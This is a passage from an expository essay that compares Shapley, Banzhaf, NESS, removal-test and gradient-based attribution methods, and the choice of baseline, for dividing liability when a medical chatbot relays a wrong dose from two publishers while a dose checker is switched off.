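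The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other parties present. With two others, it gives 1/3 each to having none, one or both present. The Banzhaf value gives these cases 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because it weights every set of other parties equally and two of the four possible sets contain exactly one party. The difference grows with the number of parties. With twenty others, sets of eight to twelve parties get about 74 percent of the weight under the Banzhaf value and 24 percent under the Shapley value.

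The totals also differ because exactly one party completes the harm in every order of arrival, whereas a set can contain several necessary parties or none. For example, A and D are both necessary when B is absent, but nobody is necessary when three fires burn together and each is sufficient to cause the harm. Shapley shares of a harm that occurs must therefore add up to 1, but Banzhaf values need not.

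*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses a formula that connects the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Suppose each of the other parties contributes with probability p instead of 1/2. D then tips the outcome with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and A does so with probability p(1 − p). At p = 1/2, these probabilities are the Banzhaf values, 3/4 and 1/4. Averaging them over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, 2/3 and 1/6. At p = 1, when all the others contribute, they are 1 and 0, the results of the but-for test. The three methods therefore differ only in their assumption about how likely the other parties are to contribute.

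That assumption can greatly change what defendants who duplicated one another pay. If ten publishers had supplied the wrong dose, each would pay about $5,500 under the Shapley value but only about $580 under the rescaled Banzhaf value, which would leave D to pay about $594,000.

### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give a philosophical argument for the rescaled shares. It has four premises:

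1. Whether an action was a cause is a yes-or-no matter, which the NESS test settles.
2. Several sufficient sets of actions can be present on one occasion, and one action may be necessary to more of them than another.
3. An action that was necessary to more of these sets made a larger causal contribution overall.
4. To compare people, we need each person's share of the total, so the shares must add up to 1.

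One of their examples has the same structure as the wrong-dose case. One action is necessary to three sufficient sets and the other two are necessary to one each, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Voting specialists call this measure the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index. On this argument, rescaling is justified because the aim is to compare people.

The claim that more sets mean a larger contribution is the easiest to doubt. D was necessary to three sets, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}, but the patient suffered only one injury. A skeptic can accept the count but say it measures how easily the injury could have happened without each party, not how much of the injury each party caused.

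Even those who accept the claim have to decide which sets to count. The usual form of the NESS test counts only minimal sets, which are no longer sufficient if any member is removed. The wrong-dose case has two, A with D and B with D, so each publisher's share would be 1/4 and D's would be 1/2, saving D $60,000.

Braham and van Hees reject the minimal count using the example of a five-member committee. A proposal passes if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. In this case, all five vote for it. Counting only minimal sets gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Counting every set in which a member's vote is necessary gives member 1 11/23 and each of the others 3/23, which is much more plausible.

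They also count actions instead of people. Suppose three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and each toxin alone would have killed the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 buys firm 3's business and pours in both toxins, counting firms would give firms 1 and 2 a share of 1/2 each, although the river contains the same toxins as before. Counting actions and adding up the shares for each firm's actions gives firm 1 a share of 2/3.

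This rule splits contributions into smaller units, which is a disputed step. Suppose firm 1 pours in 2 liters of a toxin, firm 2 pours in half a liter of the same toxin, and 1 liter is enough to kill the fish. If each firm's contribution is treated as a whole, firm 2 is not a cause. Braham and van Hees instead divide the toxin into five half-liters, any two of which are enough to kill the fish, and give firm 2 a share of 1/5.

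The rule has an odd result in the wrong-dose case. If A had supplied two documents with the wrong dose and B one, D's share would be 7/10 and each document's 1/10. A would pay $120,000, the same as with one document, while D would pay $60,000 more and B $60,000 less.

### Contribution and liability

Ferey and Dehez credit Braham and van Hees with bringing game theory to degrees of causation, but prefer the Shapley value. They rely on two of Shapley's axioms, efficiency and additivity. The unscaled Banzhaf value violates efficiency, and the example of the two patients shows that the rescaled value violates additivity.

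Braham and van Hees had already questioned additivity, arguing that combining two situations creates a new structure of causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the scores to add up. Their argument seems wrong for the two patients, since putting their losses in one table doesn't change what caused either injury. But a court can avoid the problem by dividing each loss separately. For the first patient's injury alone there is nothing to add, so additivity gives no direct reason to charge D $400,000 instead of $360,000.

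Both sides assume that contributions come in degrees. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, treats being a cause as all-or-nothing but accepts degrees of contribution, and he uses them to decide what a defendant owes:

1. Tort law is a system of corrective justice, in which wrongdoers repair the losses that their wrongs cause.
2. Several causes can bring about a loss together. Each is fully a cause, but each contributes to the causing only to some degree.
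3. A defendant should therefore be liable for the loss only to the degree to which the wrong contributed to causing it.

His measure of contribution uses probabilities instead of counting sets. *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) corrects his example of a harm with two causes, drunkenness and a rainstorm. If the probability of the harm is 0.9 given the drunkenness and the background conditions, and 0.2 given the rainstorm and the same conditions, the drunkenness contributes 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rainstorm contributes 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

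In the wrong-dose case, the result would depend on whether the background includes the other parties' mistakes. If it doesn't, no party could have caused the injury alone, so all three probabilities are zero and the formula has nothing to divide. If it includes the usual rate of such mistakes, someone has to estimate that rate.

Kaiserman's conclusion conflicts with joint and several liability. If A's contribution was 1/5, A would owe the patient only $120,000 even if B were bankrupt, and the patient would bear B's share. A defender of joint and several liability can accept that contributions have degrees but reply that A was fully a cause of an indivisible injury. Corrective justice could then require A to pay for the whole injury and leave A to seek the others' shares afterwards. In *Paroline*, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court came closer to Kaiserman's position by limiting what one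 offender owed to an amount that matched his relative role. The defender's reply fits Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which would have made him liable for the entire loss.

Braham and van Hees don't draw Kaiserman's conclusion. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war, and a senior officer who could have overruled the order stays silent. The index gives each officer half of the causal contribution, but the senior officer is more responsible because of his authority. They consider the index useful for comparing people's responsibility only when those people's conduct was equally culpable, or when responsibility means only causal contribution.

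Other philosophers reject degrees of causation. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio questions an argument from the ethics of war that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute very little to an unjust war. If causation has no degrees, that argument needs another basis, and a court would need another reason to reduce the damages a defendant owes for being "less of a cause".

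### Why machine-learning researchers use it

Engineers have more practical reasons for choosing the Banzhaf value. In data valuation, they score each training example by how much it improves a model. The equivalent of the harm table lists how well a model performs when trained on each subset of the examples. Training involves chance, so the same subset can produce different results on different runs.

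Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, tested how much the randomness of training affects the scores. They valued 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in that randomness. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leaving out one image at a time.

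Wang and Jia also proved that, among all measures that satisfy Shapley's axioms other than efficiency, the Banzhaf value withstands the most noise before two clearly different examples can swap places in the ranking. Noise does the most damage in the sets with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, so none is especially vulnerable. Its stability did not always make it more useful for finding mislabeled examples. In tests on 13 datasets, it did better than the Shapley value on eight, did worse on four and tied on one.

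The Banzhaf value also takes little computation to estimate. For a chatbot with twenty documents, an auditor can toss a coin for each document, run the chatbot on the ones that come up heads, and repeat. A document's estimated value is the rate of harm in the runs that included it minus the rate in the runs that didn't, so every run contributes to every document's estimate. Wang and Jia proved that this subtraction can't estimate the Shapley value, however the sets of documents are chosen.

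Later research partly supports the claim of stability. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, changed the performance measure from accuracy to the F1-score, another common way to grade a classifier. On seven of eight datasets, the rankings under the two measures agreed more closely for Banzhaf than for Shapley. On the Titanic passenger data, the agreement was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley, so the Shapley ranking partly reversed. On the eighth dataset, Shapley did better, at 0.67 against 0.40.

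*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings under some changes of measure. When a filter dropped the lowest-scoring 10 percent of examples, between 2 and 5 percent of all examples were kept or dropped depending on the measure. An auditor who can choose how to measure harm could therefore influence who ranks as its main cause.

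Researchers now apply the value to parts of running systems too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) scores four fields of a prompt by how each affects the number a language model gives. It computes the exact values, which is feasible because four fields have only 16 combinations. *Compositional RL* (2026) computes exact Banzhaf and Shapley values for groups of four language models working together, and compares them with scores from the removal test. The removal test's scores correlated at 0.61 with the Banzhaf values and 0.66 with the Shapley values. The removal scores were almost always lower, because when one model was removed, others with the same skills could make up for it. A and B score zero on the but-for test for the same reason.

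For larger systems, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a simpler model to a sample of runs and calculate either value from that model. With such methods, the choice between the two values depends less on how much computation each requires.

Wang and Jia don't require the values to add up to the total, because performance scores usually aren't amounts of money and many uses need only a ranking. Neither reason applies to dividing damages, where the total is $600,000 and each defendant wants to know what to pay. The engineers' case for the Banzhaf value therefore supports using it to find the documents most worth investigating, but not to divide the damages.

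### When nobody knows what else was present

The unscaled value measures the risk that a party would tip the outcome if we didn't know what the others had done. A hospital could use it before any accident, when deciding whether to pay for a dose checker or for more careful publishers.

Even then, giving each factor the odds of a fair coin is a poor substitute for using real rates. Suppose one hospital in ten runs without a checker, and each publisher independently has a 5 percent chance of printing the wrong dose. Switching off the checker (D) would then change the outcome in 9.75 percent of cases, and an error by A would change it in 9.5 percent. D's value was three times A's when every set was equally likely, but with these rates the two are almost equal.

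The values also depend on which parties the auditor lists. If the auditor adds the maker of the language model, and the baseline for that party is having no model at all, the values of A, B and D all halve, because the coin toss now removes the chatbot from half of the imagined cases.

After the injury, the log shows that both documents were in the collection and the checker was off. A court asking what caused this patient's injury has little reason to treat each of those facts as if it had been equally likely to be true or false.

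## Removal tests and gradients

Once a log has shown which documents the chatbot read, an auditor can take one of them out and run the system again. This is the removal test, also known as leave-one-out or ablation, and it applies the but-for test to a machine. For a language model that answers from a set of texts, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source i as

score(i) = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without i).

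Here R is the model's response, Q is the question and C is the set of sources in the prompt. P is the probability that the model would produce exactly that response. A score near zero means the response would have been about as likely without the source.

Suppose the chatbot in the wrong-dose case gives its answer with probability 0.92 when it reads both documents, 0.90 when it reads only one and 0.01 when it reads neither. Publisher A's score is log(0.92/0.90), or about 0.02, and B's is the same. Removing both documents gives a score of log(0.92/0.01), or about 4.5.

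The formula measures the probability of the exact wording, which can mislead an auditor. If A's document had changed only the chatbot's phrasing, A would get a positive score even though the nurse would have read the same dose without the document. An auditor can avoid this by scoring only the words that state the dose.

The test needs one run for each source and one with all of them, which takes a lot of computation for long prompts. Liu and colleagues made it more than 300 times faster with several shortcuts, such as using a smaller model from the same family. Another shortcut is to test whole paragraphs first and then test sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This relies on the sentences' scores roughly adding up to their paragraph's score, and on one set of questions the sums and the paragraph scores correlated at 0.97. But if two paragraphs state the same dose, removing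 either one hardly changes the output, so the program may discard both before testing any of their sentences.

### Duplicated documents and duplicated agents

Duplicates are common in ordinary documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents, using an existing benchmark that marks where each answer is. In 19.5 percent of their test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document. Among all the questions they checked, 26 were about financial reports, and 14 of those had such a duplicate.

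They then repeated questions that a model had answered correctly, first with the marked location covered and then with every known copy of the fact covered. The table shows how often the answer stayed correct. The last column is for facts that appeared only in the marked location.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Marked location covered | All known copies covered | Marked location covered, no copy elsewhere |
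|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, covering the marked location left 30 of the 32 answers correct, but 13 of those failed once the other copies were covered too. A removal test on the marked location alone would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in those 13 cases. The samples are small, but the gap is large for all four models. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 17 questions correctly with every known copy covered, so it must have had another way to get those answers, such as inferring them from nearby figures or knowing them from training.

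Covering every copy of a fact can show that an answer depends on that fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model read. In the wrong-dose case, removing both documents would show that the dose came from the publishers, but not whether the chatbot relied on A's text, B's text or both.

Teams of AI agents have the same problem. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had three agents work on medical questions and graded the answers from every combination of agents, which let them calculate exact Shapley values. In one case the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0 points, while the removal scores were 0, 8 and 0. Those numbers would result if either of the first two agents could earn the same 6 points and only the second could earn another 8. Over 50 cases, agreement between the two methods'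 rankings was only 0.575, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Jiang and colleagues also consider the case where every agent has an identical clone. If three identical agents would each earn the full 14 points alone, every removal score is 0 and every Shapley value is 14/3. Both results assume that each clone can fully replace the others. Real copies of an agent might only partly replace one another, and the removal scores would then be small instead of zero.

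Some researchers think duplicates should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how much a piece of text reveals about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt reveals. They argue that repeating an instruction five times shouldn't make it five times as important. In their example, someone looking for a café gets the same directions from two people and different directions from a third, and follows the shared advice. They say the first of the two who agreed should get most of the credit and the second almost none. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero under their method, so neither of the two would get any credit.

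Their score also did no better than the removal test in one of their own experiments. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, tested on the small, early language model GPT-2, the two methods had identical results on both reported measures. Such a score can help to shorten a prompt, as long as nobody deletes both copies because each scored zero. An audit that relied on it would clear both A and B.

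A model's memory can also act as a duplicate source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value with a false one in every passage a model had retrieved, then asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it was relying on its training. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could test, depending on the model. When they checked whether removal scores could have identified those claims, the scores reached only 0.541 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

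An automated audit could therefore blame the wrong company. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a rule to AttriBoT that attributes everything to the model's own knowledge if no passage has a positive removal score. Two identical documents can meet that condition. The program would then trace the wrong dose to the model's training, although the chatbot had copied it from the publishers. Abbas and colleagues' substitution would reveal the mistake. If an auditor put a different number in both documents and the chatbot repeated it, the auditor would know that the dose had come from the documents.

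### Redundancy inside neural networks

Researchers who study how neural networks work often switch off one component at a time and watch how the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either one alone can bring the third close to its maximum activity. Switching off one of them barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would leave both out of the explanation.

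Networks also contain backup components that take over when another component is switched off, which is a form of preemption. Mueller expects the removal test to find the main component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensated fully, removing the main component would leave the output unchanged, and the test would miss both.

Mueller offers an argument about overdetermination but no experiment. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. He also notes that parallel causes inside a network often add up, so that each has a measurable effect. The experiments with duplicated documents don't settle whether components can be overdetermined in this way, because they changed only the model's input.

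His most thorough remedy is to test components in groups, but a network has far too many groups to test them all. He therefore recommends adding causes as well as removing them, by activating a component where it would normally be inactive and checking whether the behavior appears. This works for the two fires because either one alone burns down the lodge.

Adding one party's contribution at a time doesn't work for the wrong-dose case if all the parties start at their baselines. Adding A's document alone does no harm, because the checker is on. Removing it from the actual situation changes nothing, because B's document is still there. A therefore fails both tests, although it passes the NESS test. The auditor has to leave the checker off while adding the documents. The removal test helps here because it shows that D's switch was necessary. But any two of the three pushes would have sent Paul's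 car over the edge, so in that case the removal test identifies nobody, and the auditor has to try pairs.

Mueller also warns against joining the results of separate tests into a chain. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a dangerous document might trigger a safety check that protects the patient. An auditor who tested each step separately could conclude that the patient was safe because of the document. To apply the but-for test, the auditor has to measure how each removal affects the final outcome.

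### Why a slope can be zero

Gradients take much less computation than removal tests. The gradient of an output lists, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through a neural network computes all these rates, however many inputs there are.

A slope describes a small change, while the but-for test concerns a complete removal, and the two can disagree. Take the function

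f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises with x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Let x be the number of passages in which one publisher states the wrong dose, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Removing the passages lowers the output from 1 to 0, so together they are a but-for cause. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, because the output has already leveled off.

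Now suppose two publishers supply one passage each, so that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) with a = b = 1. Both slopes are zero, again because the output has leveled off. The but-for test also returns two zeros, because either passage is enough on its own. The gradient therefore misses a but-for cause in the first example, and in the second it fails in the same way as the but-for test.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced *integrated gradients* in 2017 to deal with outputs that level off. Instead of using the slope at the actual input, the method averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. For an input i with actual value x(i) and baseline x′(i), the score is

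IG(i) = [x(i) − x′(i)] × the average slope of f in input i over the points x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1.

With one publisher and two passages, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as the removal effect. With two publishers, the average slope for each is also 1/2, but each distance is 1, so each publisher scores 1/2.

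| Example | Removal test | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One publisher, two passages | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two publishers, one passage each | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its output at the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, corresponds to the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value and means that the scores depend on the baseline the auditor chooses.

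### Owen's multilinear extension

The equal split between the two publishers is also their Shapley value. A construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972, the *multilinear extension*, shows how slopes and Shapley values are related. It turns the harm table into a smooth function by letting each party i contribute with some probability p(i), independently of the others. The function F is the expected harm:

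F = the sum, over every set S, of v(S) × [the product of p(i) for the parties in S] × [the product of 1 − p(j) for the parties outside S].

For the wrong-dose case, with d, a and b as the three probabilities, this gives

F = d(a + b − ab).

This function is linear in each probability when the other two are fixed, so the slope for each party is the expected harm when that party certainly contributes minus the expected harm when it certainly doesn't. The slopes are a + b − ab for D, d(1 − b) for A and d(1 − a) for B.

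| Where to measure the slope | D | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At d = a = b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | But-for verdicts |
| At d = a = b = 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Banzhaf values |
| Average along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Shapley values |

A party's slope is its chance of tipping the outcome, so these are the same values that Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu's formula gives.

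Integrated gradients, applied to F with all parties at zero as the baseline, average along such a line and give the Shapley value for any harm table. If each of the other n − 1 parties contributes with probability t, the probability that a particular set of s of them contributes and the rest do not is t^s × (1 − t)^(n − s − 1). The average of this over all t is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the weight in Shapley's formula.

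The integrated gradients of a real network need not be Shapley values of its harm table, because F is only one of many smooth functions that match that table. The table below compares F with two others that also match all eight rows of the harm table.

| Function | D's integrated gradient | A's and B's, each | D's part of $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(a + b − ab) | 2/3 | 1/6 | $400,000 |
| d × min(1, a + b) | 3/4 | 1/8 | $450,000 |
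| d(a² + b² − a²b²) | 7/15 | 4/15 | $280,000 |

D's bill varies by $170,000 across the three functions, although removing documents or switching on the checker has the same effect in all of them. The functions differ only for partly present documents and a partly disabled checker, neither of which existed at the hospital. The slope at the actual input is no more reliable. If a network's output leveled off before d reached 1, D's slope would be zero, although D is a but-for cause.

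For text, it isn't even clear what it means for a document to be partly present. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce a model's attention to a piece of text, but they note that researchers haven't agreed on how to do this. An auditor who wants the slopes of F can avoid the problem by running the chatbot with each document either fully included or left out.

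### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores from methods that are both complete and linear do not give reliable answers to some questions, even when the scores are calculated exactly. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Linearity is essentially Shapley's additivity axiom, applied to models.

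The theorem concerns the model's behavior near the actual input, such as whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, because both outputs changed from 0 to 1. But if each trend continues, a small increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second, and the score doesn't show this difference.

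Bilodeau and colleagues compare such scores with guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raise" 70 percent of the time will be right in 70 percent of the cases where the output would rise and 30 percent of the cases where it would fall. These two rates add up to 100 percent, as they do for any way of guessing. By the theorem, the two worst-case rates add up to no more than 100 percent for any rule that turns complete and linear scores into an answer.

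These rates are worst-case, meaning they are the lowest over a class of possible models. The class must be varied enough to include models that behave one way near the input and very differently farther away, a condition neural networks easily meet. The theorem shows that a user who has only the scores can't rule out a network that behaves in the opposite way. It doesn't show that the scores mislead for a typical network.

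The plain gradient can answer the question if the change is small enough, because it describes the model's local behavior. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. They find that this can outperform many of the more complex methods.

Other researchers sometimes overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their scores. It also doesn't contradict the link between the Shapley value and the NESS test, which concerns whole contributions that are either present or at their baselines. For the two models with a single input, the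 score of 1 correctly gives the effect of removal. The theorem matters more when a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped.

One response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity, building a complex model's scores from those of very simple models. This might suit an engineer who only wants to understand a model, but a court dividing damages would lose the guarantee that the shares add up to the loss.

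A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proves with computer-checked theorems that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, which means that they vary together. The order of a collinear pair is no better than a coin flip, so if two publishers always print the same doses, a ranking that puts one above the other may mean nothing. Caraker and colleagues make the ranking more stable by averaging SHAP scores over several models, but only one chatbot answered the nurse, and the average describes what similar chatbots tend to do.

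### Gradients as a screening tool

Gradients are useful in an audit for choosing which documents to test first. They can't support a finding that a document was a cause, because a slope doesn't show what would have happened without the document. A low score is also a poor reason to clear a document, because the slope can be zero when another document contains the same information. Practitioners typically discard inputs with small average SHAP scores, a habit that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines.

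With better mathematics, gradients can reliably replace removal tests under some conditions. Liaw and colleagues note that ordinary gradient scores have no guarantee of accuracy and can underestimate the effect of removing text. Their method also uses how the gradients change, and it estimates a removal score for every word fragment in a prompt. The number of model runs depends on how much error the auditor will accept, not on the length of the prompt. Its accuracy is guaranteed only if the higher-order effects shrink quickly enough, and the experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method saves time but does not solve the problem of duplicates, because even perfectly estimated removal scores would be zero for A and B.

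To solve it, an auditor has to remove and restore documents in groups. In the wrong-dose case, this could work as follows:

1. Use integrated gradients to find documents that may have influenced the dose, and search the collection for others that state the same dose.
2. With the checker still off, remove all of these documents and run the chatbot. If it still gives the wrong dose, there is another sufficient source to find, such as the model's training.
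3. If the wrong dose disappears, put the documents back one at a time, each time without the others. Any document that brings the wrong dose back passes the NESS test.

This takes three runs for A and B, not counting the search. For twenty suspect documents it takes 21, while the full harm table takes more than a million. The auditor has to repeat the runs if the chatbot's answers vary. If the chatbot repeats a dose only when two documents agree on it, no single document will bring the wrong dose back, and the auditor has to test up to 190 pairs.

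## How the choice of baseline decides who is a cause

The comparisons so far have removed a publisher's mistake by deleting its document from the collection. An auditor could instead replace the document with a corrected version. If A's document states the right dose, it contradicts B's. Suppose the chatbot then gives no dose, the nurse looks up the dose elsewhere, and nobody is hurt.

With deleted documents as the baseline, A is not a but-for cause and its Shapley share is $100,000. With corrected documents as the baseline, the same injury requires both mistakes and the switched-off checker, so all three parties are but-for causes and owe $200,000 each.

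The auditor could also treat the two publishers differently. Suppose A still maintained its page on the drug and should have corrected it, while B had stopped covering the drug and should have withdrawn its old page.

| What replaces the wrong documents | But-for causes | NESS causes | D owes | A owes | B owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both deleted | D | A, B and D | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
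| Both corrected | A, B and D | A, B and D | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| A's corrected, B's deleted | A and D | A and D | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

In the last row, B is not a cause even under the NESS test. With or without B's page, the chatbot gives the wrong dose if A's page is wrong, and the patient is safe if A's page is right. B's mistake therefore never makes a difference, although the chatbot used B's text in its answer.

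These results depend on the probability, q, that the chatbot repeats the wrong dose when its sources conflict. With corrected documents as the baseline, D's share is (1 + q)/3 and each publisher's is (2 − q)/6. If q is 1, the shares are the same as with deleted documents. If q is 1/2, D pays $300,000 and each publisher pays $150,000. An auditor can estimate q by running the chatbot many times, but those runs can't show whether the baseline should be a deleted document or a corrected one.

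### What courts compare the conduct with

Courts in negligence cases already have an answer to that question in principle. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had done its duty. Ferey and Dehez build this into the but-for test by imagining that the person had acted "non-tortiously", meaning without committing the wrong. In *Garrison v. Deschutes County*, the court imagined the same waste station with a warning sign. A *lawful-conduct baseline* applies this rule to the harm table by keeping the party present but assuming it did what its duty required.

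In a claim about a defective product, the matching baseline is the same product without the defect. In many American states, a person who says a product's design was defective must describe a reasonable alternative design, which serves as the baseline.

The rule follows from what the injured person has to prove, which is that a breach caused the harm. The imagined world should therefore differ from the real one only in the breach and its consequences. Removing a party's whole contribution also removes what the party was entitled to do, which is how the maker of a sound language model came to bear part of the liability.

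Deletion can also wrongly count a careless party as a cause. Suppose A never checked its dose, but the only source it could reasonably have checked was an official label with the same misprint. A careful publisher in A's position would have printed the same wrong dose. A's carelessness therefore made no difference under a lawful-conduct baseline, and A owes nothing, but under deletion A passes the NESS test and owes $100,000.

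However, putting lawful conduct in every row of the table also creates a problem in this example. A's wrong dose now appears in every row, because A would have published it even with proper care. If B's duty was to withdraw its page, B's mistake never changes the outcome, and D owes the full $600,000. But under *Anderson v. Minneapolis* and the usual reading of section 27, an innocent sufficient cause does not excuse a careless one, so B should still count as a cause.

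The auditor can solve this by treating the party being judged differently from everything else. To test B, the auditor removes A's document from the set of conditions, as the NESS test allows, and compares B's actual page with its withdrawal. B and D are then enough for the injury, and B is necessary to that set, so B is a cause. To test A, the auditor removes B's page and compares A's actual document with the one A would have published after a proper check. Both contain the wrong dose, so A is not a cause.

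### Vague duties and several lawful choices

Applying a lawful-conduct baseline requires specifying the duty, which "reasonable care" often leaves unclear. Suppose A checked none of its doses, although a proper check of this one would have revealed the error. If reasonable care meant checking every dose, A would have corrected its document and the patient would have been safe. If it meant checking a random fifth of them, the error would still have had an 80 percent chance of being missed. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so A's breach is a cause under the strict standard but not under the lenient one. *AUDITA* also found that changing the duty standard can reverse a verdict.

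The court has to consider the standard anyway, since it can't find a breach without some idea of what A should have done. But a jury may agree that A was careless without agreeing on what care required. An auditor can then test each standard that the evidence supports and report whether the result changes. Often it won't change. For example, if D could have met its duty either by leaving the checker on or by having a pharmacist review each answer, and both would have stopped the dose, the result is the same under either standard.

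The choice of baseline matters when two lawful acts would have led to different outcomes. Suppose A could have met its duty by either correcting its page or withdrawing it. If A had withdrawn the page, B's page would have caused the injury anyway, so A would say it would have withdrawn the page. The patient would say that A would have corrected it.

One way to choose the baseline is to ask what A would probably have done. If A had found forty earlier errors and corrected the page every time, its claim that it would have withdrawn this page is hard to believe. This makes the choice a question of fact, but A holds most of the evidence. A publisher that usually withdraws its pages could also owe less than one that corrects them.

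Another way to set the baseline is to choose the lawful act closest to what A actually did. A published a page with a wrong number, so the smallest change is to put the right number on it. The closest lawful act is less clear for a company that released a chatbot without enough testing, because it could have tested the chatbot for longer, released it to fewer hospitals or not released it at all.

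If both publishers are in the same position, A is a cause whether the pages would have been withdrawn (under section 27) or corrected (under the but-for test), and only its share changes. But where A should have corrected its page, B owes nothing if it should have withdrawn its own page and $200,000 if it should have corrected it. The law therefore settles the baseline only when the court has identified both the breach and what the party would have done instead. Otherwise, the law narrows the choice to a few lawful acts, far fewer than the software allows.

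### What replaces a missing input

Attribution software also has to replace any input it removes with another value, but there is usually no legal duty that determines what that value should be. A loan applicant's income isn't wrongful, for example, so there is no lawful income to substitute for it.

Let f be the model, x the actual input and S the set of features kept at their actual values. The table v(S) now lists the model's output instead of the harm. Sarpong and Commey define three common ways to fill it in:

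- With a *fixed reference*, every feature outside S takes its value from one chosen input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- With *interventional values*, the features outside S come from a reference distribution, such as past applicants, and v(S) is the average of f(x_S, x′_rest) over that distribution. The values in S don't affect which x′ is drawn.
- With *conditional values*, v(S) is the average output over cases that match x on every feature in S, written E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

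Names for baselines vary between papers. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) calls a baseline "random" if it ignores the features in S and "interventional" if it follows the causes and effects among the features. An expert's report should therefore give the baseline's formula as well as its name.

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of a fixed reference using the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give each feature 1/2, because neither feature has any effect without the other. With (1, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients give x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. Similarly, if two parties were both necessary for a harm, treating one party's conduct as given would make the other responsible for all of it.

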